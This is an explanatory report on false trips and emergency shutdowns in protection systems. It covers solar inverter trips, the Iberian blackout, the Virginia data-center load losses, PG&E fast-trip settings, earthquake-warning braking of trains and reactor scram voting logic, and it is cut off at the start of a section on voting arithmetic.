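| Tripped on a reading of very low frequency | about 700 MW | No |
| Paused while the voltage was below 90% of normal | about 450 MW | Yes |
| Tripped on excess direct current | about 100 MW | Cause not found |

(The rounded figures add up to slightly more than the measured total.)

The frequency error came from measuring over too short an interval. A fault shifts the voltage wave abruptly, which is called a phase jump. Frequency is the rate at which the wave moves through its cycle, so an inverter that measures very briefly registers the shift as a change in frequency. At 60 Hz, the wave moves through 216 degrees in 10 milliseconds, and at 57 Hz it moves through about 205. If a fault sets the wave back by 11 degrees in that time, the inverter calculates a frequency just under 57 Hz, although the grid is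 still running at 60 Hz.

The inverters were set to trip within 10 milliseconds at 57 Hz or below. Recorders on the western grid showed that the true frequency never went below 59.867 Hz, and the loss of solar power caused that small dip. When the manufacturers later played recordings of the fault into their inverters, one model again gave readings close to 57 Hz.

Base rates alone made such a reading suspect. The frequency of a large grid cannot fall by 3 Hz in a few milliseconds, because thousands of tons of rotating machinery resist any change of speed, while line faults happen every day. A reading below 57 Hz that lasts for milliseconds is therefore almost certainly caused by a fault, but one that lasts for seconds may be real. The manufacturer and the California grid operator agreed to add a delay of five seconds before a low-frequency trip, more than a hundred times as long as the fault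 had lasted, and two seconds before a high-frequency trip. They also agreed that a tripped inverter would restart after 150 seconds instead of the usual five minutes or so.

The 10-millisecond setting came from a reading of NERC's standard for generator protection, which lists how long a plant must stay connected at each frequency. In the West, the required time was 180 seconds at 59.4 Hz and 0.75 seconds at 57.3 Hz, and the entry for 57 Hz and below was "instantaneous trip". The manufacturer and the solar developer took this to mean that a plant had to trip immediately. NERC's investigators recommended clarifying that a plant may trip at those frequencies if it needs to protect its equipment. If the false reading had been 57.3 Hz, the plant would have had to stay connected for about 18 times as long as the fault lasted.

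The inverters behind the 450 MW that paused at low voltage had measured the voltage correctly. Inverters of this kind stop sending current when the voltage is below 90% or above 110% of normal, and resume when it recovers. Their output took about two minutes to return. Many manufacturers had taken their default settings from a standard for small generators on local distribution lines, where prompt disconnection is a safety feature that keeps a generator from energizing a part of the network that has lost its main supply. The US electrical code required inverters to carry a certification based on that standard, even in large plants that were supposed to stay connected. The event involved 26 solar developments and ten inverter manufacturers, according to NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018), so buying from different suppliers did not protect against the shared default.

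Simulations showed that a single transmission fault could pull the voltage below 90% at about 7,200 MW of inverters in the region. NERC concluded that inverters that pause should return to full output within five seconds, before the frequency falls far enough to disconnect customers. Making them keep producing during a voltage dip was harder. One manufacturer estimated that 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement, and the makers of some other inverters no longer existed.

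Southern California had 11 such losses between August 2016 and May 2017, and similar ones have followed elsewhere. In May 2021, a normally cleared fault near Odessa, Texas, led to a loss of more than 1,100 MW of solar power at plants up to 200 miles away (NERC, 2021). NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report* (2023) describes another widespread loss in Utah in April 2023. The longer delay dealt with one way that inverters misread a fault, but they have many other settings.

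### The Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025

On 28 April 2025, generators across Spain disconnected because of high voltage, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. This caused a total blackout of mainland Spain and Portugal. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and took 16 hours to restore it, while Portugal lost 5,900 MW and took 12 hours.

ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout of 28 April 2025. It was the most severe on the European grid in more than 20 years and the first of its kind, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026).

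The voltage on an alternating-current grid depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth each cycle as electric and magnetic fields build up and collapse. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it, which lowers the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. When such a plant disconnects itself, it stops absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rises at nearby plants.

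The sequence below comes from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar power trips in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar power trips in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar power trips in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency is falling, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
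| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The first three losses totalled 2,010 MW in 20 seconds. Continental Europe holds fast reserves against a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, so the grid should have survived losing that power alone. But the voltage was also rising, which tripped more generators. Automatic systems then disconnected customers, the standard remedy for falling frequency. This could not stop an overvoltage, because customers' demand helps hold the voltage down.

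Some of the disconnections were probably premature. The panel found that many protection settings diverged from the applicable requirements or did not suit the needs of the system. A plant that trips at a voltage it was required to tolerate has tripped falsely under the grid's rules. If its setting complies with the rules but still disconnects it when the grid needs it most, the rules are at fault. The panel's briefing does not divide the lost megawatts between these two cases, and the panel was not asked to assign liability.

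One inverter company reported that household-scale solar units under 1 MW had tripped, but the panel investigating the Iberian blackout could only estimate the total in Spain. Small units can trip on high local voltage even when the transmission voltage is within limits, according to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*. Such a trip looks unexplained to the transmission operator, although the voltage at the unit may have been too high.

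There were several main causes besides false trips. Earlier that day, the Spanish and French operators had damped power oscillations in a way that also reduced the load on lines, which raised the voltage. Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network, close to the voltage at which plants disconnect, while Portugal allowed up to 420 kV. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules expected and faced no financial penalty for this. The Spanish operator switched its shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of their capacity was in use, and staff had no time to connect the rest. Without any premature trips, the operators might have had more time, but the voltage would still have been rising, with little equipment able to bring it down quickly.

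The blackout also started an argument about Spain's reliance on renewable energy, which the Spanish government and some experts reject as the cause (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026). The panel's findings do not fully support either side. Wind and solar plants with fixed settings did nothing to counter the rising voltage, but they had those settings because of how Spain regulated them, and the conventional plants that were supposed to control the voltage did so poorly.

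The Iberian blackout also shows a limit of precision as a measure. After the first trips, a plant that detected an overvoltage was often right, and its own trip then caused a real overvoltage at the next plant. Each plant's alarms could therefore be mostly true even though the trips together blacked out two countries.

### Northern Virginia, 10 July 2024

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers. A data center protects its computers with an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which powers them from batteries or a flywheel when the grid voltage dips, until the voltage recovers or a diesel generator starts. Battery systems normally return the load to the grid soon after the dip ends, while flywheel systems usually stay on backup until someone switches them back.

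At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line. The line's breakers reclosed automatically after each trip, but the damaged arrester was still there, so every attempt caused another short circuit. NERC's *Incident Review* gives the times of the six faults, each of which cut the nearby voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

| Voltage dip | Seconds after the first | Duration in milliseconds |
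|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 |

The line's protection worked properly every time, but the customers' own equipment disconnected about 1,500 MW of data-center load from the grid. About 1,260 MW of that dropped off at the third voltage dip and stayed off for hours.

The data center operators told NERC about a control that counts voltage dips. It typically transfers the site to backup power after three dips within a minute and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) adds that the load was spread over about 60 connection points at 25 to 30 substations, none larger than 85 MW. No one would have noticed if only one of these had disconnected.

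Each switch to battery was defensible. According to Bauer, data centers follow the ITIC curve, a computer-industry guideline on voltage disturbances. Under it, equipment needs to survive a complete loss of voltage for only 20 milliseconds. All six dips were deep and lasted at least twice that long. The control that kept the load disconnected after the voltage had recovered caused the damage to the grid.

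These dips had a single cause, and the line's reclosing spaced them so that three arrived within 16 seconds. The counter registered each one as a separate disturbance, and three separate disturbances in a minute would be good evidence that the supply was failing. If it had required five dips in a minute, it would not have acted, because no 60-second period contained more than four.

The loss of load left generators briefly producing more power than the grid used, so the frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage rose to 107% of normal because lightly loaded lines produce more reactive power than they consume. Operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which raise the voltage. NERC judged that neither rise threatened reliability but warned that larger losses of load could.

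### Northern Virginia, 22 July 2026

A similar event took about 1,500 MW off the grid in the same area in February 2025. The next, on 22 July 2026, was more than twice as large. It began at 7:56 a.m., when a conductor on a 230 kV line pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it and caused a short circuit. Preliminary findings by Dominion Energy, the local utility, point to improperly tightened bolts that made the sleeve overheat. Dominion scheduled a formal root-cause analysis for September 2026.

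The relays cleared the fault in two to three cycles, and the breakers tried to reclose the line, as in 2024. The line first opened at 7:56:09, and attempts to reclose it failed at 7:56:25 and 7:56:30. Dominion recorded a loss of 2,970 MW at 7:56:33 and another of 1,099 MW at 7:57:40. Together these exceed the net fall of 3,869 MW in Dominion's area, possibly because some of the load had already returned. PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, or 3.8%. Early reports, including McLaughlin's (2026) same-day article *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*, put the loss at a little over 3,000 MW.

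| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Load lost | about 1,500 MW | about 3,800 MW |
| Largest single drop | about 1,260 MW, 16 seconds after the first fault | 2,970 MW, 24 seconds after the first fault |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Return to the grid | hours later for most of the load | within 30 minutes |

Operators brought PJM's supply and demand back within the permitted range in about nine of the 30 minutes that the rules allow. Equipment automatically disconnected capacitor banks, and operators connected reactors to lower the voltage. Customers reported flickering lights, and sensors registered voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago, according to McLaughlin. One data center fed current back into the short circuit during three of the attempts to restore the line.

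PJM's preliminary explanation is that the data centers disconnected because they could not tolerate the dips, and that the loss of their load raised the voltage enough to disconnect the second group. If so, earlier disconnections caused a real overvoltage, as in Spain. The last attempt to reclose the line may also have contributed, since it failed at 7:57:30, ten seconds before the second drop. The first large drop came only after repeated reclosing, which is consistent with the dip counters of 2024, but the preliminary findings do not identify the control that acted.

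PJM reported that Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, called the data centers "too sensitive" and said they were "disconnecting too early". Shalin Savalia, who designs data-center power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the 2024 equipment was not too sensitive, but that nobody had coordinated two protection schemes, the line's reclosing and the data centers' counters. The 2024 evidence supports Savalia for most of the lost load, since the counters explain 1,260 of the 1,500 MW. The published evidence for 2026 is not yet enough to settle the question.

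### Ride-through rules

Ride-through is the ability of equipment to stay connected during a brief disturbance of voltage or frequency. A ride-through rule usually sets a curve of depth against time, so equipment must tolerate a deep dip for a fraction of a second and a shallow one for longer. The equipment may disconnect if a dip is deeper or longer than the curve allows. The rule lowers the false positive rate for short disturbances, but it delays disconnection when a disturbance turns out to be serious, which can cause some added wear or damage.

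Solar and wind plants were the first to get ride-through rules. PJM approved voluntary guidelines for them in 2019, and mandatory standards followed. For data centres, the process has moved faster since the Virginia events. On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 ("Essential Actions") alert on computing loads, the most serious of its three alert levels, with responses due on 3 August. According to Power Magazine, NERC is asking grid planners to collect each site's UPS settings, models of its protective devices, the voltage and timing at which it reconnects, and how fast its load rises and falls.

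The alert mostly gathers information. On 16 July, federal regulators ordered NERC to file its first reliability standards for computing loads by the end of 2026. Those will cover connection requirements and modeling data, and NERC expects to add a binding minimum level of ride-through in 2027. The size of site that will have to register is unsettled. Wharton gives a draft threshold of 50 MW at 100 kV or more, and Power Magazine gives one of 20 MW at 60 kV or more. PJM is considering its own requirements. A PJM executive said at an operating committee meeting on 6 August that they need to be in place before the load connects, according to Utility Dive's *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (2026).

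Ride-through requirements for large electronic loads took effect in Texas on 1 August 2026. When a site's settings are in doubt, the Texas grid operator advises planners to assume that the site trips if the voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it stays disconnected for the rest of the simulation. All six of the 2024 dips would meet that test. Owners who document better performance can have planners use the real figures, which gives owners a reason to find out how their equipment behaves.

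Some of the change is in software. One UPS design presented at a NERC technical conference (NERC, 2026) takes all its power from the battery when the voltage is between 15% and 50% of normal. If the voltage recovers within 1.5 seconds, the UPS returns quickly to the grid and does not record the event as a switch to battery operation. Below 15%, the voltage must recover within 250 milliseconds. The 2024 dips, to between 25% and 40% of normal for less than a tenth of a second, were well within these limits.

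### The owners' case for tripping early

A data-centre owner who disconnects from the grid at the first sign of trouble loses very little, because the building runs on batteries and then on diesel, and customers notice nothing. If the UPS waits and the voltage does not recover, servers fail and cooling may stop. Bauer notes that data-centre operators regard cooling as critical after a disturbance. Savalia writes in Power Magazine that transferring to battery does no harm while losing power to a rack is disastrous, and that the industry chose its thresholds when it was too small to have a noticeable effect on the grid.

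The break-even rule shows why both sides can be right. Suppose a needless transfer costs the owner 1 unit and a justified one saves 1,000. The break-even precision is 1/1,001, so a threshold that produces hundreds of false alarms for each real emergency is sensible. Now suppose that 60 sites leave together and that this costs everyone else on the grid 60,000 units, or 1,000 per site. With that harm included, a needless transfer costs 1,001 units, and the break-even precision rises to 1,001/2,001, or about 50%. The results differ because the owner bears only about a thousandth of the harm from a needless transfer. An owner acting alone therefore has no reason to wait, and waiting would hardly reduce the total harm.

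Waiting before disconnecting would also burden the owners. Savalia, who supports ride-through, lists fault recorders, tests that swing the voltage by 10% while the computers are running, firmware that its makers never meant anyone to adjust this way, and design changes that take years. Some installed equipment cannot ride through faults. Solar inverter manufacturers raised the same objection in 2017, and it applied to a significant share of their products.

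Savalia asks utilities in return to publish how they reclose the lines that feed data centers, so that owners can set their equipment accordingly. NERC suggests that utilities consider voltage-sensitive loads when setting up automatic reclosing. In the 2024 event, the line's first reclosing attempt came half a second after the fault, and the next ones came about 16 and 21 seconds after it. If the utility had delayed those later attempts until more than a minute after the fault and left the rest of the sequence unchanged, no counter would have registered more than two dips in a minute. The half-second attempt would still have restored the line after most temporary faults.

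## Power lines and trains set to stop on weak evidence

Automatic reclosing restores power quickly after most faults on an overhead line. But if a wire has fallen into dry grass, each attempt to restore power sends current through it again and can start a fire. California's utilities therefore turn reclosing off in fire-prone districts and set their equipment to cut power on weaker evidence of a fault. Railways in Japan and around San Francisco brake their trains on earthquake warnings, although the shaking is often harmless. The designers of both systems expected and accepted many unnecessary power cuts and train stops.

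### Faster trips and no reclosing

A distribution circuit carries power from a substation to homes and businesses. It has a circuit breaker at the substation, reclosers (breakers that can open and reclose automatically) along its length, and fuses on its side branches. Under ordinary settings, the breaker and reclosers wait long enough for the nearest fuse to melt, so a tree limb on one street's wires cuts power only to that street.

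Fast-trip settings make the breaker and reclosers react at a lower current and remove most of the delay. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's page *Protective Equipment and Device Settings (PEDS)*, these settings cut the power within a tenth of a second. At the same current, a fault lasting a tenth of a second releases a tenth as much heat as one lasting a full second, so it is less likely to throw off sparks or molten metal that can ignite grass.

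Under fast-trip settings, the breaker opens before a fuse can melt, so a whole circuit or a large part of it loses power. With reclosing off, the line stays dead until someone has checked it. A twig that blows against a wire and falls away would normally make the lights blink, but with these settings it can leave hundreds of homes dark for hours. Colorado Springs Utilities, which uses similar settings, automatically tries to restore a line several times outside the fire season but not at all in high-risk weather.

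Even sensitive settings miss some faults, because a wire touching dry ground or a tree may carry less current than a few houses use. In July 2021, a tree that had fallen against a distribution line owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the main utility in northern and central California, started the Dixie Fire. Two of the line's three fuses had blown, but the third wire stayed live for hours. The fire burned more than 960,000 acres.

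PG&E began a fast-trip pilot that summer on 11,500 miles of distribution lines. In 2022 it extended the settings to all its circuits in the state's high fire-threat districts and some nearby circuits. San Diego Gas & Electric had started around 2010 and Southern California Edison in 2018. San Diego's engineers switch the sensitive settings on remotely when they forecast extreme fire weather. Faults are more likely to be dangerous on those days, so a larger share of the trips is worthwhile.

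### Two-thirds fewer ignitions

PG&E's *Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings* reports 68% fewer ignitions in 2022 than the weather-normalized average for 2018 to 2020. For 2024, PG&E reports a 65% reduction from the 2018–2020 average without mentioning a weather correction, so the two figures may not be comparable. Both cover lines with the settings enabled in high fire-threat districts and count only ignitions that PG&E must report to the CPUC, broadly those that spread more than a meter. PG&E's *2025 WMP Annual Implementation Report* counts 57 reportable ignitions in these districts in 2025, the fewest on record, and only one of them reached ten acres.

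Correcting for weather matters because a wet year has few ignitions regardless of the relay settings. Suppose the old settings led to one ignition on each day of high fire danger, and the baseline years had 60 such days a year. A new year with 40 such days and 20 ignitions has 67% fewer ignitions than the baseline, but only 50% fewer than the old settings would have produced in the same weather. PG&E calls its baseline weather-normalized in a footnote to the 2022 figure but does not give the method, so an outsider cannot check how much of the 68% depends on the correction.

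PG&E was also working to prevent fires in other ways. It has buried more than 900 miles of line, and in 2025 its crews inspected vegetation along 78,000 miles of distribution line and worked on 1.3 million trees. A comparison with earlier years therefore overstates the effect of the relay settings. Comparing ignitions per fault on similar days, with the settings on and off, would better isolate their effect. Still, the settings probably contributed substantially, because they directly reduce the heat of a fault and the fall of about two-thirds is large.

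How many fast trips are false depends on what they are meant to detect. Colorado Springs Utilities tells customers that they will lose power only if there is "a direct safety issue", such as a downed line or a branch touching equipment, and nearly every fast trip is correct by that standard. But the settings are meant to prevent fires, and most faults would not have started one even in summer. Most fast trips are therefore needless for fire prevention, even though the relay has measured a real fault.

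### Who loses power

Since the program's first season, the CPUC has required PG&E to report on its performance every month. In October 2021, Marybel Batjer, then president of the CPUC, wrote to PG&E that it seemed to have introduced the settings with little forethought about their calibration, customer outreach, or the medical needs of vulnerable people. Batjer warned that the outages could be life-threatening for people who depend on electricity to stay alive.

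Utilities can announce a planned shutoff before a windstorm, but a fast trip comes without warning, so people who use breathing machines at home have no chance to charge a battery or go somewhere with power beforehand. Homes on well water also lose their water because the pump stops.

Small towns in the Sierra foothills had frequent and unusually long outages that first summer, according to YubaNet's *PG&E reverts settings on fast trip feature* (2021). PG&E told customers there that the settings had caused "more frequent, longer-duration outages", and restored the ordinary settings in November after rain. Several parties filed a motion asking the CPUC to regulate the program, according to the commission's *EPSS Fact Sheet*. A second state agency, the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, now requires utilities to explain in their wildfire plans when they enable such settings, how effective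 the settings are and how they affect reliability.

Some of PG&E's changes make each trip less disruptive. It has cleared vegetation along selected lines, assigned crews to restore power, and improved communication between devices so that a fault cuts off fewer customers. It also offered portable batteries to customers with medical equipment in high-risk areas, and generator rebates to those who rely on wells (PG&E, 2022).

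### Braking before the shaking arrives

An earthquake sends out two main kinds of wave. The faster P-wave rarely causes damage, and the slower S-wave does most of the shaking. Sensors near the source can detect the P-wave and send an alert by cable or radio, which travels faster than either wave. The S-wave takes roughly half a minute to reach a place 100 kilometers from the source, so a system that needs ten seconds to detect the earthquake and send the alert gives about 20 seconds of warning there.

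That is too little time for a person to approve a stop but enough to slow a train. JR East, which runs several of Japan's Shinkansen (bullet train) lines, has seismographs along the tracks, inland and on the coast that trigger an emergency stop. During the magnitude-9 earthquake of March 2011, the system slowed trains from 171 to 43.5 miles per hour, according to the Mineta Transportation Institute, a transport research center in California. A train's energy of motion grows with the square of its speed, so this removed about 94% of it. All 27 trains in service stopped safely, according to the Government of Japan's *We Are Tomodachi Disaster Prevention Edition 2015* (2015).

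The warning helps less when the earthquake is close. In 2011 a Shinkansen test train was entering Sendai station at 72 kilometers per hour when its driver felt strong shaking just as he saw the stop signal, and the train derailed, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board (2013). A Shinkansen in service derailed in the 2004 Chuetsu earthquake, and another did in March 2022 despite automatic braking. Investigators suspected that a second jolt had knocked the 2022 train off the rails, according to Nation Thailand's *Tohoku Shinkansen possibly derailed by quake's 2nd jolt* (2022). A detection rate based only on whether an alert went out would count some alerts that came too late to help.

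BART, the rail system of the San Francisco Bay Area, receives earthquake warnings from ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs for California, Oregon and Washington. BART slows its trains automatically when the predicted shaking exceeds intensity IV ("light") on the Modified Mercalli scale, a 12-step measure of shaking at a given place. Trains that normally run at up to 70 miles per hour slow to about 27, and BART may hold them for at least five minutes. They return to normal speed sooner if the earthquake proves to be small. BART's *October 16* (2025), a notice about an earthquake drill, lists the removal of human response time as an advantage of the system.

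A train that needlessly slows from 70 miles per hour to 27 for five minutes loses only about three minutes, and one that stands still for five minutes loses five. BART also slows trains carrying passengers every quarter to test the system.

Inspecting the track takes longer. After a real earthquake in February 2026, BART slowed its trains while crews checked the track, and it warned of delays of up to 20 minutes across the system (Hoodline, *East Bay Quake Jolts Commute as BART Slows Systemwide*, 2026). If there was no earthquake, BART can skip the inspection once seismologists withdraw the alert.

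### False alerts, and an earthquake that did not happen

Japan's Meteorological Agency sends earthquake warnings to many railways at once, so a single mistake can stop several of them. In August 2009, a faulty update made the agency's system overestimate an imperceptible tremor, and Tokyo Metro briefly suspended eight subway lines, The Japan Times (2009) reported. A false alarm in 2013 delayed 228 trains on 38 JR West lines, according to International Business Times' *False Alarm Japan Quake Alert*. On 1 August 2016, the agency warned of a magnitude-9 earthquake under the Tokyo region when none had occurred, and the railway company Keikyu stopped every train on its main line, The Japan Times (2016) reported.

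ShakeAlert began sending public alerts in October 2019 and sent its first completely false one on 4 December 2025. At 8:07 a.m. it reported a magnitude-5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, and people as far away as San Francisco received phone alerts telling them to drop and take cover. The software had mistaken data from five seismometers for an earthquake. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) attributes three of the false readings to faulty communications between Reno and the processing centers, one to a broken seismometer, and one to ordinary city noise.

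ShakeAlert uses voting logic, which requires several stations to agree before the system reports an earthquake. This rule is weaker when a single fault affects several stations (common-cause failure), and here the faulty communications produced three of the five false readings. *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) reports that Angie Lux, a scientist on the project, said the software, which had safeguards against bad data, should have discarded these readings. After the false alert, operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations, which reduced the chance of another mistake but probably also the system's ability to detect a real earthquake there.

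BART's trigger threshold should have kept the phantom earthquake from stopping its trains. USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert® Message Summary* (2025) gives a predicted intensity of 5 in Carson City but only 3 in Sacramento, and San Francisco is even farther away. Phones received the warning because an app can deliver alerts at a lower predicted intensity than BART uses. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) explains that the same low threshold brought alerts to Oakland, Berkeley and Concord in June 2026 for a real magnitude-5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County, which people in those cities barely felt.

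ShakeAlert's precision ranges from almost perfect to almost zero, depending on how a false alert is defined. Lux, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined the 95 events that the system estimated at magnitude 4.5 or more between October 2019 and September 2023 in *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system*. The Congressional Research Service counted the public alerts over the same period in *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System*, a briefing for the US Congress.

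| What counts as a true alarm | True alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| An earthquake happened | 94 of 95 events | 99% |
| An earthquake happened within 100 km and 30 seconds of the estimate | 88 of 95 events | 93% |
| The earthquake did more than minor damage | few or none of 41 public alerts | near zero |

Counts of missed earthquakes vary too. The Congressional Research Service counts 12, of which ShakeAlert mislocated seven and underestimated five. Lux, Smith and colleagues count three that were detected but badly mislocated, plus four for which the system produced no solution. Most of these failures occurred at the edges of the sensor network. Errors there can also produce excessive alerts. In 2021, phones across northern California received a warning of a magnitude-6 earthquake near Lake Tahoe that turned out to be magnitude 4.7, according to Lin's *ShakeAlert sends false alarm about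 magnitude 5.9 earthquake in California, Nevada*.

### How much false alerting is worth it

In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) concluded that a warning system would be wrong much of the time even if it knew an earthquake's magnitude and location perfectly from the first instant, because two earthquakes of the same size and distance can shake a place very differently. The actual shaking typically differs from the predicted median by a factor of about two.

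In a simulation of ten million earthquakes, a user suffers damage when the ground acceleration exceeds 20% of *g*, the acceleration of gravity. An alert counts as false if the shaking that follows is weaker than that, even if the earthquake was real. Acting only when the predicted shaking exceeds 20% of *g* catches just 28% of damaging earthquakes. Small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones, so most damaging shaking comes from earthquakes that are predicted to be harmless but shake the site unusually hard.

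A lower trigger catches more of them. Whether the additional false alerts are worthwhile depends on r, the cost of the damage divided by the cost of the protective action. If D is the share of damaging earthquakes that the user catches and P is the precision of the alerts, their formula for the share of preventable cost that the system saves becomes

cost reduction = D × (1 − 1/(r × P)).

The D outside the bracket is the damage avoided, and the term with r is the cost of acting on every alert, true or false. The result is positive only if P exceeds 1/r, the break-even precision in different notation. The table combines the simulated alert rates with this formula. Minson and colleagues themselves give the 28% and 80% savings for r = 100.

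| Act when predicted shaking exceeds | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false | Saving, r = 100 | Saving, r = 5 | Saving, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48.6% of *g* | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 20% of *g* | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% | 8% |
| 8.2% of *g* | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% | −49% |
| 6.4% of *g* | 84% | 79% | 80% | 4% | −116% |

A user with r = 100 does best with the lowest trigger, although four in five alerts are false. At r = 5, the best of these triggers is 8.2%. Minson and colleagues give the example of a printer who pays $200 to stop presses that would otherwise suffer $1,000 of damage. At r = 2, the 8.2% trigger does more harm than good, and the user should wait for a prediction of 20%. A nuclear plant may be an even worse candidate for a low trigger, since Minson and colleagues cite a cost of more than $250 million for an emergency shutdown.

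For railways, Minson has weighed false alerts against derailments. According to PreventionWeb's *California earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms*, a system with an excellent chance of warning about the damaging earthquakes that strike a place about twice a decade would probably also send about four false alerts in that time. Slowing a train needlessly is "a small price to pay", it says. BART's trigger fits this advice, because it is set just above intensity IV, and shaking at that level seldom damages anything.

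Low triggers also give users more warning time. A large earthquake grows for many seconds, so the first estimate of its size is often too low. When a magnitude-7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino in December 2024, ShakeAlert's first estimate, 15 seconds after the start, was 5.6 (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026, *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*). Places with potentially damaging shaking had at most 5 to 55 seconds of warning. A user who waits for a prediction of strong shaking loses some of those seconds. In simulations of the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye, alerts at a predicted intensity of 3 or 4 gave up to 20 to 30 seconds of warning in places where the shaking reached intensity 6 to 8 (*Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*).

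The savings in the table are best cases because the simulated system never mistakes noise for an earthquake and never sends a warning too late. The formula also gives every false alert the same cost. That is reasonable for a train, whose brakes respond the same way however many false alerts came before, but people may respond differently after repeated false alerts.

### The same test for power lines

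Low precision is tolerable on a railway because slowing a train causes little disruption, ends within minutes and does no lasting harm, while a derailment happens too fast for a person to prevent and can kill hundreds. Fires from power lines can also start too fast for a person to prevent, since a spark can ignite grass in an instant, and the damage can be enormous. But an outage lasts hours rather than minutes, because the utility has disabled the device that would restore power.

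Some invented but plausible figures illustrate how much the weather can matter. Suppose a fast trip cuts off 1,000 customers for three hours, at $10 per customer per hour, so the trip costs $30,000. If one ignition in 1,000 on a dry, windy day grows into a fire that does $10 billion of damage, the average ignition costs $10 million. That is about 333 times the cost of a trip (r ≈ 333), so the settings pay for themselves if at least one trip in 333 prevents an ignition. On a damp day, when perhaps one ignition in 100,000 becomes such a fire, r falls to about 3, and nearly one trip in three must prevent an ignition.

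If PG&E's 65% reduction in 2024 also held in 2025, the utility would have had about 160 ignitions that year without the settings instead of 57, so the settings prevented about 100. This estimate is probably too high, since tree trimming and buried lines also prevented some ignitions. If preventing one ignition justifies 333 outages, preventing 100 would justify more than 30,000 outages a year, but if it justifies only three, the total falls to about 300. The settings are therefore easy to defend in fire weather and hard to defend after rain, which supports San Diego's practice of enabling them by forecast.

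Customers' losses also vary widely around the average of $10 an hour. For most households an outage means spoiled food and a lost evening, but for someone on a breathing machine it can be fatal. Passengers on a slowed BART train share the delay fairly evenly, and the braking protects those same passengers. Foothill residents also benefit from fewer fires, but so do many people downwind who never lose power.

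PG&E has an incentive to let its lines trip too easily. Wildfire liabilities drove the company into bankruptcy in 2019, whereas customers bear most of the cost of an outage. Data-center owners have a similar reason to disconnect early.

Better relay settings alone cannot remove the danger to people who depend on medical equipment, because any setting sensitive enough to prevent fires will still cause some needless trips. In 2025 PG&E supplied more than 2,100 portable and 1,600 permanent batteries to customers at risk from fast trips and planned shutoffs. A battery reduces the harm a needless trip does to a household without making the line more likely to start a fire.

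## Emergency shutdown of reactors and process plants

A false earthquake alert may delay a train by a few minutes, but a US nuclear reactor that shuts down unexpectedly takes about 11 days on average to return to full power, according to NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a tally on a trade website. Reactors and chemical plants still shut themselves down without human approval, because a loss of core cooling or a runaway reaction can develop faster than operators can diagnose it. Designers try to prevent needless shutdowns without missing real emergencies, mainly by requiring several sensors to agree.

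### Why protection is separate from control

A reactor protection system monitors quantities such as pressure, neutron level and the water level above the fuel. When one of them passes its limit, the system inserts control rods into the core, where they absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Operators call this a scram. In a pressurized-water reactor, the most common kind, electromagnets hold the rods above the core, and the rods fall when the system cuts the current. A power failure has the same effect. Engineers call this design fail-safe because a broken wire causes a needless shutdown rather than preventing a necessary one.

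The equivalent in a refinery or chemical plant is a safety instrumented system. Its sensors feed a dedicated controller, which closes valves or stops pumps when a reading passes its limit. Compressed air typically holds each valve open against a spring, so the valve also closes if the air supply fails.

Reactors and process plants both keep their emergency shutdown systems separate from the ordinary controls, which adjust pumps and valves to keep production steady. Failures of those controls are a common reason for needing an emergency shutdown. Suppose one gauge serves both the controls and the shutdown system, and it sticks at "full" while a tank is draining. The controls cut the tank's water supply, and the shutdown system does nothing because the reading is normal. If each system has its own gauge, both gauges have to fail before the emergency can start and go undetected in this way.

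### The arithmetic of voting

A channel is one sensor with its wiring. With a single channel (one-out-of-one, written 1oo1), any error in that channel becomes an error of the whole system. Voting logic combines several channels. A 1oo2 system trips if either of two channels signals a trip, a 2oo2 system only if both do, and a 2oo3 system if at least two of three do.

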